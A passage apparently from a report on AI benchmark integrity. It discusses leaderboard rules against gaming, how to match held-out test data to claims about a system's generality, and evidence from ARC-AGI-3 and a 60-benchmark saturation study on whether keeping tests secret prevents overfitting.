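| Arena | Testing several versions privately and learning from votes | Releasing a different model from the one with an early score | Removal until Arena tests the released model |
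| ARC Prize | Training on public puzzles | Targeting the hidden puzzles or manipulating results | Removal and possibly a permanent ban |

### Matching the test to the claim

All these rules permit training for the kind of task in the test. Whether such training makes a score misleading depends on what the developer claims. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al., 2024) therefore proposes that the material held back for testing should match how general the system is supposed to be.

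If an agent only has to handle one stable stream of cases, testing it on new examples from that stream is enough. If it has to do one task under changing conditions, the test needs to change the conditions too, for example by giving a website a new layout. An agent meant for a whole field needs to be tested on tasks it has never practised, and one meant for any field needs to be tested in a field its developer kept out of training. The table applies this to three imaginary products.

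| Product | The developer may train on | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| A reader of address labels for one parcel depot | The depot's past labels | Labels from later weeks, and some from any new scanner the depot plans to install |
| A coding agent for any software project | Many projects and kinds of programming task | Whole kinds of task, such as moving a program to a different database |
| An assistant for any office job | Work from many professions | A whole profession, such as insurance claims, with its software and documents |

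Heavy training on the depot's own labels is good practice for the label reader, because its performance on handwritten letters doesn't matter. The same approach would be misleading for the coding agent. If its developer trained it on thousands of bug reports and tested it on others from the same projects, the score would measure how well it fixes bugs in those projects, but wouldn't support the advertised claim.

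The proposal is hardest to apply to the office assistant, because keeping insurance out of training makes the product worse for insurers, who may be among its customers. The developer could train a trial model without insurance, test it on insurance, and then include insurance when training the product. That would measure how well the developer's method generalises, but it wouldn't directly measure the model on sale. An outside tester could instead build tasks in a field the developer hadn't thought of, but that field stops being new once developers know about it.

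There is also no agreed way to tell when a task is new. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) offers one of the few concrete tests. The test counts two games as too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This is a lenient standard. Even two identical games would only just fail it, because one program would be exactly half as long as two copies of itself.

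### Does hiding the test protect it?

ARC-AGI-3's designers concluded from the first two ARC benchmarks that hiding test questions does not prevent overfitting if the questions resemble public ones. They believe that developers overfitted to those benchmarks, deliberately or not, without seeing the hidden puzzles. A developer can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that succeeded. After training on millions of these puzzles, a model would find little that was new in the hidden set.

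The ARC designers' evidence is suggestive but limited. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly translated numbers into the colours ARC uses, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. This shows that the model had learned a lot about the benchmark, but not how much that raised its score. It may have learned the code from ARC's public puzzles, which have been on the web since 2019. The designers conclude that hidden tasks should differ in kind from any public examples, which is close to Kapoor and colleagues' proposal.

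A broader study also casts doubt on secrecy. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language benchmarks for saturation, the point at which a test can no longer reliably separate the best models. They took the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$, divided it by its standard error, and converted the result into an index:

$$R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}},\qquad S=e^{-R^2}.$$

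An index near 1 means the top five scores are too close to tell apart. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Benchmarks with private test data did no better than those with public data. Akhtar and colleagues advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone.

The advice is sensible, but the comparison behind it is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the true saturation rate among private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The study could easily have missed a large benefit from keeping benchmarks private.

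Saturation is also different from overfitting. Top models may score alike because they have all memorised the test or because they have all mastered the task. A private test that prevented all memorisation could still saturate because the models had mastered the task, and Akhtar and colleagues note that saturation can be a sign of real progress.

They found that age and test size predicted saturation more consistently than secrecy did. The effect of age was modest, with 43% of benchmarks less than two years old saturated, compared with 55% of those over five. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. The index also treats a test of $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt n$. If the best models score around 80% on 10,000 questions and the top five lie within 3 points, the index is about 0.75, which counts as high saturation. With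 the full 10,000 in the formula, it would be almost zero. Using the full number for every benchmark kept their order much the same but left only 18% in the same saturation category.

Hiding a test prevents the most direct kind of contamination, since a model can't recite answers that were never in its training data. But this protection weakens as the test is used. To test a company's model, ARC Prize has to send its hidden puzzles to the company's servers, so it asks the company to agree not to keep any data and calls this set "semi-private". Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions like those in SWE-bench Verified.

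It doesn't stop models from becoming good at the kind of task in the test. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. By September, Astra, using OpenAI's memory features, had nearly perfect scores on the benchmark's hidden games. ARC Prize regards this as real progress in adapting to unfamiliar environments, but we can't tell from the score alone how much of the improvement came from practice on similar games.
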